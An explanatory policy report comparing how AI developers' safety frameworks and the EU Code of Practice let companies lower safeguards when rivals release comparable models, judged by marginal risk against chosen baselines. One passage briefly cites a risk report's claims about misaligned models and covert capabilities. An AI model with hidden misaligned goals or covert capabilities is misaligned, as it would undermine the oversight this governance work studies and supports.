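# Relaxing AI safeguards when comparable models are already available

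## What does it mean to judge a model's risk against a baseline?

Several companies that build the most capable AI models have safety policies that let them lower their protections if another developer has already released a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. Similarly, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets a provider skip some duties for a model that resembles one already assessed, or that is less capable than one anybody can download. In both cases, the assessor asks how much danger a model adds to a world that already contains other tools, and the answer depends heavily on which tools the assessor counts.

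### Thresholds and safeguards

The company policies in question are called frontier safety frameworks. In these published documents, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it then requires. The first appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to write one. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London. Most frameworks cover a short list of extreme harms, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously in dangerous ways.

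At its core, a framework is a promise that if a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the developer will apply a stated set of safeguards. One such threshold is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making and using a biological weapon. The safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, vetting users, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Developers sometimes apply safeguards before the tests are conclusive. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter "ASL-3" protections while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

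The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members then included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, distinguishes two thresholds in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The first concerns a model's capabilities, and the second concerns whether training or deploying it is acceptable. Once a model crosses the first, the developer asks whether the safeguards reduce the danger enough to go ahead.

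Safeguards take time and money. Filters use extra computing power, and strict monitoring can hinder legitimate research. A developer therefore has reason to ask whether a given safeguard makes anyone safer. It may not if a would-be attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

### Absolute and marginal risk

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence by a large group of researchers under Yoshua Bengio, defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Absolute risk is the total of this, whatever else is available. Marginal risk is a difference:

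marginal risk = risk in the world with the model − risk in the baseline

The baseline is the situation the assessor chooses to compare against. A model can have high absolute risk but low marginal risk if the baseline is already bad. A low marginal figure alone doesn't show how high the total risk is, since an increase of one percentage point could be from 2% to 3% or from 60% to 61%.

Assessors prefer marginal risk largely because they can hope to measure it. To estimate the absolute risk that a model contributes to a biological attack, they would need to know how many people will attempt one, how many of them will use the model, how often attempts succeed with its help, how often police or suppliers stop them, and how many people die when they don't. Williams and colleagues point out that catastrophes are rare and depend on context, and that there is little data on them. AI developers have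 no equivalent of the historical component failure rates that nuclear engineers can start from, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers' risk estimates are mostly qualitative. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, nobody can turn a model's test results into reliable risk figures without strong assumptions about how people will use it.

A comparison avoids some of this. An experimenter can give two groups of novices the same task, one group with the model and one with a search engine, and compare how often they succeed. The difference is informative even if nobody knows how many people would attempt the task for real, and any danger that is the same with or without the model cancels out. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to an organisation that wants to replace an existing process with an AI system. The correct answers needed to score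 either one are often missing, because outcomes arrive late or never, or because the data would cost too much, so *MARIA* compares the two with each other.

The experiment measures uplift, meaning how much the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, which is only one part of marginal risk. If the model also leads more people to try, the difference in success rates won't show it. The baseline can also be hard to measure. A developer can run the search-engine group itself, but a rival's model runs on the rival's servers, behind safeguards that outsiders see only in part.

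### Where the idea came from

Marginal risk entered AI policy through a dispute about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and whose release can't be undone. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), a Stanford policy brief had urged practitioners to judge these models relative to closed models or existing technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned that advice into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They were responding to a debate in which researchers kept failing to address each other's arguments. One group had found that open language models could produce accurate information about pandemic pathogens, and another had replied that the same information was on the internet.

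Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst first identifies the threat, including the attacker and their resources, then establishes how much risk exists without open models, and third, what defences exist without them. The fourth step is to present evidence of the risk that the open model adds. The fifth is to assess how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and the sixth is to set out the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They noted that this did not make the studies wrong, but that the studies could not by themselves show that open models had increased the danger. In a summary for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, they called an MIT study a cautionary tale because it lacked any comparison with closed models or web search.

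The method can produce a high estimate of marginal risk as well as a low one. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for the automated search for software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could tune an open image model to depict a particular person, unskilled people could then run it, and good defences were hard to think of. Both judgments date from early 2024 and concern the models of that time, so they are better evidence about the method than about current systems.

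The paper let analysts choose the baseline, which could be the status quo or another reference point, even a hypothetical one. It also warned that it did not offer a complete framework for release decisions, because it had no way to weigh the benefits of a release against the marginal risk. A company rule that sets the level of safeguards by marginal risk relies on the concept more heavily than the paper did.

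The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* described a broad consensus on judging the openness of models by their marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as the extent to which a model increases risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. It applies the definition to open-weight releases and notes that some companies also state their own risk tolerance in these terms. The comparison has partly reversed since Kapoor and colleagues asked how much risk an open model added when closed models already existed, because a developer may now ask how much its closed model adds to the risk from open ones. Most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with a baseline, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

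### The baselines in use

The simplest baseline is a person with textbooks and a search engine but no AI model. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 that used internet access as the baseline and found that language models gave no significant advantage in obtaining the information for a biological attack. This baseline does not change when new AI models are released, though it can change as the internet does. Experimenters also have to keep AI-written answers out of the search results for the comparison to be valid.

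Another option is to compare the model with the tools available at a fixed past date, such as 2023. The baseline then includes older AI models but not newer ones. The Frontier Model Forum values the consistency of this standard but doubts that a developer could keep to it alone while others release models with weaker safeguards. It also objects that a fixed baseline ignores changes in threats that are unrelated to AI.

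A developer or outside evaluator can also compare a new model with the developer's previous one, as the UK's AI Security Institute did in 2024 with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This comparison is practical because the developer has full access to both models, and the baseline changes only when the developer releases another model.

The developer loses that control with a competitor baseline, because the reference point becomes whatever other companies currently offer. It matters a good deal whether the competing model is closed or open-weight. The owner of a closed model can tighten its filters, ban a user or withdraw the model at any time, so a developer that relaxed its safeguards in response may no longer have a reason for doing so. An open-weight model stays available permanently, and users can remove its safeguards with modest effort, so the relevant measure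 is its capability without them.

Williams and colleagues also list comparison with human performance on a task. This helps describe what a model can do, but it doesn't by itself show what an attacker gains from having the model.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) reviewed the published frameworks and found that developers don't always make clear which of these they mean.

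### One model, three verdicts

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose a novice completes a dangerous task 2% of the time with the internet alone, 3% with a model from 2023, 9% with a rival's unguarded model, and 10% with a new model whose safeguards are switched off. Suppose the developer allows an uplift of at most 5 percentage points.

| Baseline | Success in the baseline | Success with the new model | Uplift | Verdict |
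|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 2% | 10% | 8 points | Over the limit |
| A 2023 model | 3% | 10% | 7 points | Over the limit |
| The rival's unguarded model | 9% | 10% | 1 point | Within the limit |

The new model is the same in every row, so if a thousand novices tried the task with it, about a hundred would succeed no matter which row the developer reports.

A five-point limit on uplift caps the success rate at five points above the baseline. The cap is 7% if the baseline is the internet, 8% if it is the 2023 model, and 14% if it is the rival's model. With the rival's model as the baseline, the developer could release something noticeably more dangerous than the present model and still pass, and the cap would rise again if the rival released something stronger.

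The same numbers also show why the competitor baseline appeals to people who take safety seriously. Suppose safeguards would cut the novice's chance of success with the new model from 10% to 4%. If the novice knows about the rival's model and can switch to it freely, they will still succeed 9% of the time, so the safeguards lower the danger by one percentage point instead of six. This result depends on both assumptions about the novice.

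Real frameworks are seldom this explicit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they typically lack quantitative risk thresholds like those used in aviation or nuclear power. When a framework defines its limit with a phrase such as "material uplift", readers have to guess how large an increase it permits and what baseline the developer measures it from.

### Where a baseline can enter a rule

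It also matters where in a rule the comparison is made. It can be part of the definition of the threshold. In the frameworks that Williams and colleagues reviewed in October 2025, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each defined or assessed dangerous capability partly by what a model adds to existing tools, and Microsoft explicitly counted open-weight models among those tools. If a developer measures the model in the example against the rival's, the uplift is one point and the model never crosses the threshold. No special safeguards are then required, so the developer has nothing to relax and no exception to announce.

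In the same set of frameworks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make the comparison later, when the developer decides which safeguards a model over the threshold needs. The Frontier Model Forum describes Anthropic's policy of that period as combining a fixed 2023 baseline, used to first assess a model's danger, with a provision on less careful rivals, used to decide the safeguards that follow. Under such a rule, the model in the example shows seven points of uplift and counts as dangerous. The developer may then argue that weaker safeguards are enough because the rival's model is already available. Outsiders have more information for judging the decision in this case, because the developer has classed the model as dangerous and has to explain why it is giving it less protection than its own policy prescribes.

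The comparison can also determine how much checking a developer has to do. The EU Code, for example, lets a provider skip part of the assessment for a model that resembles an earlier one. The 10% in the example might then never be discovered, because nobody would have run the trial that produces it. If the new model is less similar than the provider believed, the provider has no test result that would reveal the mistake before release.

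## What do developers' safety frameworks allow when a rival is less careful?

According to Williams and colleagues, at least six of the thirteen developers that had published a framework by October 2025 took their competitors' models into account. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if it meets a list of conditions. Anthropic first ruled out considering competitors' models, later allowed it, and in 2026 rebuilt its policy around what its competitors do. Google DeepMind has a narrower provision about protecting model weights from theft. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have no exception, because under their definitions a rival's model can keep a new one from counting as dangerous.

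### OpenAI

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no provision on rivals, but the company added one in the second version, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and it sets two thresholds in each field. A "High" model significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards during development as well.

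Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework, "Marginal risk", covers cases where another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a system could raise the risk for everyone and limit what its own safeguards can achieve, so it reserves the right to adjust "the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It may do so only if it can "rigorously confirm" that the other developer has built or released such a system, and judges that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

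None of the other five developers attaches as many conditions as OpenAI. Still, OpenAI doesn't explain what rigorous confirmation involves, and section 4.3 doesn't require anyone outside the company to check it. OpenAI also gives no figure for a meaningful increase, so the one-point difference in the invented example above might or might not count as one. The trigger is wider than it needs to be, because the wording of section 4.3 could cover an unguarded model that a rival has developed but not released, even though such a model is no help to most attackers.

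OpenAI's blog post announcing the framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), is stricter on this point. It describes a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, and says OpenAI "would first" confirm the change in the landscape, acknowledge the adjustment and assess its effect. This suggests that OpenAI would announce the adjustment before lowering its safeguards. Section 4.3 of the framework doesn't specify when the announcement must come, or require OpenAI to name the rival or publish its evidence about the rival's model.

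OpenAI's "more protective" floor could mean either that its safeguards are stronger than the rival's or that an attacker gets less out of its model than out of the rival's. If OpenAI's model is more capable, it could meet the first standard but not the second, since it may still let more dangerous help through despite having a better filter. Under either interpretation, the floor drops if the rival weakens its safeguards further.

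OpenAI's clause covers a whole capability area, such as biology, so a single unguarded rival model could allow OpenAI to lower its requirements for all its models in that area. Each model would still have to meet the condition on overall risk, which should rule out relaxing the safeguards on a model much stronger than the rival's. But section 4.3 doesn't provide for restoring the safeguards if the rival later adds its own. The clause also covers rivals with Critical systems. OpenAI has promised to halt its own development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it doesn't say whether a rival's Critical system could allow it to relax that commitment.

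#### The unconditional route in section 4.2

Section 4.2 of the same framework lets OpenAI consider rivals without meeting any of these conditions. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, decides whether the safeguards for a planned release are good enough. It weighs how capable the model is, what severe harms could follow, how well the safeguards work, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To assess that baseline risk, the group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, along with "any public evidence of the safeguards applied for those models".

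Suppose the group examines a filter that stops most requests for help with a biological weapon but misses some. It might find the filter insufficient if no comparable model exists, but might approve it if a rival model without safeguards is on the market, because the baseline risk is already high. OpenAI would not have to treat this as an adjustment under section 4.3, because it never fixed the strength of the filter in advance. Its framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and describes the measures in its appendix as illustrations rather than a checklist. The company could therefore weaken its standard by judging more generously what counts as sufficient.

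Section 4.2 could be read as telling the group what to look at, and section 4.3 as limiting what it may conclude. That reading is more protective and may be what OpenAI intended, but the text doesn't connect the two sections. Under either reading, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for deploying major releases and, for models beyond the High threshold, information about the safeguards. Outsiders might learn from these disclosures that a comparison with rivals had influenced the decision, although OpenAI may redact or summarise them to protect safety or intellectual property.

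#### A threshold fixed to 2021

OpenAI judges whether a model is dangerous without regard to rivals' models, at least for biology and chemistry. In that category, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Models released since then cannot raise that baseline, so rivals can affect only the later choice of safeguards.

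Of the other two fields, OpenAI sets a baseline year only for AI research, where it compares a model's effect with how its researchers worked in 2024. For cyberattacks, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". If a rival's model has already removed a bottleneck, OpenAI could argue that its own model hasn't removed an existing one. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has argued this, but a date would have ruled it out, as it does for biology.

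OpenAI has since published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. It keeps the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical threats and covers smaller disasters, starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Its passages on accepting risk and on safety mitigations contain no counterpart to section 4.3. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy it until further measures have reduced the risk enough. But OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework, so the newer document doesn't repeal section 4.3. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the April 2025 wording discussed here may change or may already have changed.

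### Anthropic

Anthropic started from the opposite position. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 19 September 2023, defined safety levels by risk relative to a baseline that left out other advanced AI systems (Anthropic, 2023). The company could later reduce a model's protections if society's defences improved or if dangerous information became more widely available by other routes, but it would not count the effects of other companies' language models. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and wrote that a catastrophic risk from other models did not make such a risk acceptable from its own.

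Anthropic's 2023 policy had one exception based on what others did. According to Williams and colleagues, who quote the policy, it applied in an "extreme emergency", for instance when "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and AI would help in the defence. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with government authorities. An ordinary competitor with a weak filter would not have qualified.

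#### October 2024 to February 2026

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated 15 October 2024, replaced the emergency exception with a much broader one, which remained in version 2.2 of May 2025. As quoted by Williams and colleagues, it applied when another developer had passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed "a serious risk for the world". Anthropic could then lower its own required safeguards, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

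Anthropic's clause had a looser trigger than OpenAI's clause of the following April, because a forecast about a rival was enough. It set no minimum level of safeguards and no standard of proof. It also stated as a premise that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small, whereas OpenAI must assess that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. OpenAI has to announce the adjustment and share information to show that its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's, while Anthropic would have had to state how dangerous the whole situation was and lobby for a remedy.

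The clause conflicted with the policy's main promise. The October 2024 version opens by restating Anthropic's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". If a rival behaved recklessly, the clause allowed Anthropic to proceed with weaker safeguards while asking the government to bring the risk down "to acceptable levels", which implies that the risk would be unacceptable in the meantime. The limit was therefore conditional on competitors keeping to something similar.

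Readers of the company's changelog could easily miss this reversal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a history of earlier versions, and its entry for October 2024 lists eleven notable changes but not the new clause on competitors. The 2026 introduction also describes the previous policy as a commitment to reduce absolute risk to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description fits the 2023 version, except in emergencies, but it leaves out the exception that the policy contained from October 2024 onwards.

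#### The 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite. Until then, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. The text below is from version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

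Anthropic now separates its own plans, which don't depend on what other developers do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says total risk depends on many developers, and a careful company that paused alone might leave the field to careless ones. It also says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following these recommendations.

The two columns differ most clearly for a model that could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon. For the industry, Anthropic recommends safeguards and security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to bypass the safeguards reliably or cause catastrophic harm with stolen weights. It expects this to require security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. For itself, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures,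 applied to a wider set of uses, along with work on early detection and advice to policymakers. It hasn't promised to meet the industry standard on its own.

The ASL-3 promise still sets a minimum for Anthropic that doesn't depend on competitors. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says it will "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections, including filters at least as robust as the original ones, though the specific measures may change. OpenAI's clause instead ties its minimum to the other developer's safeguards. Anthropic could still revise its own minimum by amending the policy, which requires a decision by its board in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors.

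#### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

The new policy replaces the clause that lowered a set of required safeguards with rules for what Anthropic must do when it cites competitors to defend a decision. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models. For each threat, the report must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and Anthropic commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk even if its marginal contribution is limited. A comparison with rivals therefore can't replace the absolute assessment.

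If Anthropic has determined that the absolute risk from systems like its own is high across the industry, and it justifies going ahead "based partly on a marginal risk analysis", it must also set out what it knows about its rivals' capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its judgment, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the analysis plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it and then inform the board and the trust.

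This is more internal scrutiny than OpenAI's clause provides, but someone has to judge whether the comparison played a major role or only a partial one. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and that officer is one of the two people whose decision would otherwise stand without further approval. The approval is also tied to the periodic report, and it is unclear how it would work for a model released between reports. Anthropic does promise a separate risk analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model.

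Anthropic's framework requires less proof than OpenAI's. Anthropic must report what it knows about its competitors, but it does not have to confirm rigorously that any of them lacks comparable safeguards.

#### When Anthropic will pause

The remaining commitments to delay are in an appendix on competitors and apply to "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic uses only for models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. A model that could help with biological weapons but does not cross this threshold would not trigger either commitment.

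Anthropic commits to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It then requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it delays until it has one or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety. It then delays until it matches or exceeds the protection those competitors provide, as far as it can judge.

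Neither commitment applies if even one competitor is close behind and can't make a strong case for safety. The older clause addressed the same situation with a similar effect, but now Anthropic doesn't promise to wait in that situation at all. The commitment tied to Anthropic's lead also ends if a rival catches up, whether or not that rival is careful.

Uncertainty about rivals keeps OpenAI's safeguards in place but leaves Anthropic free to proceed. Under section 4.3, OpenAI keeps its full safeguards unless it can prove that a rival is less careful. Under Anthropic's appendix, the duty to delay begins only once the company has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and Anthropic concedes that "in many cases" it will not have enough information to determine that a scenario applies. Since April 2026, Anthropic has stated explicitly that it may pause in other circumstances too and that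 it would "strongly consider" doing so, but outsiders couldn't easily show that it had broken this statement of intent.

The appendix also has a provision that, like the second commitment to delay, calls for Anthropic to do more when a rival is more careful. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

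### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, did not mention competitors' safeguards. Williams and colleagues quote a sentence from the second version, from February 2025, in which the company warned that it might follow its own protocols only if others in the field did something similar. Read literally, this made the whole framework conditional on what the rest of the industry did.

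Google DeepMind removed that sentence in version 3, dated 22 September 2025, but kept a provision on security levels for protecting model weights from theft. The company may adjust the level it recommends if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security applied". It says higher security would bring little benefit in that case. It may also adjust the level if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

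The comparison in this provision concerns theft, not refusals or monitoring, so a rival's weak filter would not be enough to trigger it. Elsewhere, the company says more generally that certain mitigations protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, but it does not say what it would do if they didn't. The excerpts that Williams and colleagues reproduce set no standard of proof, no duty to announce an adjustment and no minimum level of security. "Publicly available" is also ambiguous, because it could describe a model whose weights anyone can download or a closed model that the public can use online. A thief has no reason to steal the first kind, but may still want to steal the second, because using it doesn't give an attacker the weights.

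### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

These three companies published their first frameworks in February 2025, and each made the comparison part of its threshold. Meta's version is the most demanding. A model reaches its critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which Meta defines as meaning the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

Taken literally, the definition covers neither of two equally dangerous models from different developers. If either model would be enough for an attack, the attack could still happen without the other, so neither is essential. The first developer to build such a model would have to treat it as critical, but a second developer with an identical model would not. A company could therefore avoid the threshold by showing that another developer had already crossed it. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta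 applies the definition in practice, and Meta may well read it less literally.

Microsoft considers how much uplift a model provides "over and above currently available tools and information", including open-weight models. The baseline therefore changes as new tools and information become available. This comparison is one part of a broader assessment, so a small uplift does not necessarily determine the result.

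For both weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, Amazon asks whether a model gives material uplift beyond what public research or "existing tools, such as internet search" already offer. The search example suggests a baseline without AI, but "existing tools" could include a competitor's chatbot. Williams and colleagues count Amazon among the six on that broader reading, though they say only that the phrase might include other models. If it doesn't, Amazon has no competitor baseline.

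### How much the frameworks commit anyone to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compared twelve developers' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored them against 65 weighted criteria for how developers identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

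The scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. The scoring also involves subjective judgment, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. The benchmark is demanding, and a member of the same team had proposed it earlier that year. Anthropic's score predates the 2026 rewrite of its policy, so it doesn't show how the current policy would score.

The study notes briefly that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, which "could enable collective weakening of standards over time". It lists the practice alongside other kinds of discretion, such as promises that a company "may consider" pausing. The study's scores on risk tolerance bear more directly on marginal-risk clauses. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they are willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit tolerance gives outsiders a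 reference point for seeing when standards weaken. Without one, a developer can truthfully report that it has added little risk relative to a rival, but nobody can check the total risk against a stated limit.

The clauses also have limited legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under this law, but section 4.3 is in its Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards without acknowledging it, it would break a promise in the Preparedness Framework, but a regulator would need some further ground for a fine. Anthropic likewise calls its policy voluntary and deals with the definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

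### Whether anyone has used a clause

The public record up to mid-2026 contains no clear case of a developer relaxing its safeguards because a rival was less careful. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues described what the provisions would allow companies to do, but reported no company that had used them. The version history on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026) lists no change made because of a competitor. In version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic still said that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others press ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen".

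If Anthropic relied on a marginal-risk analysis, it would have to say so in its Risk Reports. In the *Risk Report* (2026) published in August, the chapter on misaligned models bases its argument on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. These claims concern Anthropic's own models and precautions, so for that threat, at least, the main argument is about absolute risk and doesn't depend on what competitors have released.

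A more recent report, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), is harder to interpret. This AI-written item on a Swedish news site relays a Financial Times report from November that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. It mentions criticism of the company's race towards AI that can build itself, which suggests that the threshold for automated research was involved. Activating part of a safety policy would normally mean applying stricter rules, so the item is not evidence that Anthropic relaxed any safeguards.

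Competitors may have influenced safeguards without any developer announcing it. OpenAI could consider rivals under section 4.2 without announcing an adjustment, and Meta needs no exception for a model that never crosses its threshold. Developers can also change the requirement itself. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic based the change on which threats it considered relevant and did not mention competitors, but the example shows that a developer can lower its own requirements through an ordinary revision, without meeting the conditions of a marginal-risk clause.

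Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite is the larger example, and the company gave competition as the reason, citing "a collective action problem" among developers. Anthropic never announced that it had used the 2024 clause, which would have required it to acknowledge the overall level of risk and make its case to the US government. Instead, it changed the policy, making its commitment to pause conditional on its rivals' position and conduct.

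### The provisions compared

"None stated" in the table refers to the provision itself, since a company may have relevant duties elsewhere in its framework.

| Provision | Trigger | Proof required | Disclosure | Floor | Current status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation, and an assessment that overall risk does not meaningfully rise | Public acknowledgement, and information to show that its safeguards remain stronger | More protective than the rival | Version of April 2025; Axios reported a planned rewrite in August 2026 |
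| OpenAI, section 4.2 | Other companies have deployed models past a threshold | A review of those models and any public evidence of their safeguards | None stated for the comparison | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | As above |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk for the world | None stated | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate | None stated | Replaced in February 2026 |
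| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead | An account of what it knows about competitors | Risk Report; approval by the board and the trust if the analysis plays a major role | Its plan to maintain ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse | Effective July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | A model is not meaningfully different from publicly available models with weaker security | None stated | None stated | None stated | Version of September 2025 |
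| Meta | A catastrophic scenario could occur without this particular model, so the model is not critical | None stated | None stated | None stated | Version of February 2025 |
| Microsoft | A model adds little to current tools, including open-weight models | A broader risk assessment that includes the comparison | None stated | None stated | Version of February 2025 |
| Amazon | A model adds no material uplift over public research or existing tools | None stated | None stated | None stated | Version of February 2025 |

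## What do EU rules let a provider skip for a similarly safe model?

Developers can rewrite their own frameworks whenever they like, but in the EU, developers of the most capable models also have legal duties. The Code of Practice that spells out these duties lets a provider (the company that puts a model on the market) skip outside testing and publication for a model that closely resembles an earlier one. It also exempts a model from its security measures if anyone can already download a more capable one.

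### The Code's legal standing

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work.

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act is vague about how providers should do all this. The Code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, is meant to supply the missing detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed it as an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance. A provider that doesn't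 sign has to show compliance in some other way.

Five of the six companies whose own frameworks take competitors' models into account have signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The sixth, Meta, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not on the Commission's list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the provisions discussed here.

CSET says that signing the Code brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a signatory complies with the Act. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in the chapter (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". So even if the Code allows a provider to skip a step, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could still find that the provider has not met Article 55.

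### Choosing a safe reference model

Under Appendix 2 of the chapter, the provider picks a "safe reference model" and then shows that its new model is a "similarly safe or safer model". It does this separately for each systemic risk, so a new model could qualify for harmful manipulation but not for cyberattacks. Every provider has to examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

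A reference model must meet three conditions:

- It went on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the chapter's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
- The provider making the comparison has "sufficient visibility" into the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- The provider has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

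The visibility condition largely determines whose models a provider can use. The chapter presumes that a provider has enough visibility into its own models. It presumes the same for another company's model only if the provider has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters. A provider will almost never have all of this for a rival's closed model. It might for an open-weight model, although downloading the weights doesn't reveal how the developer trained it.

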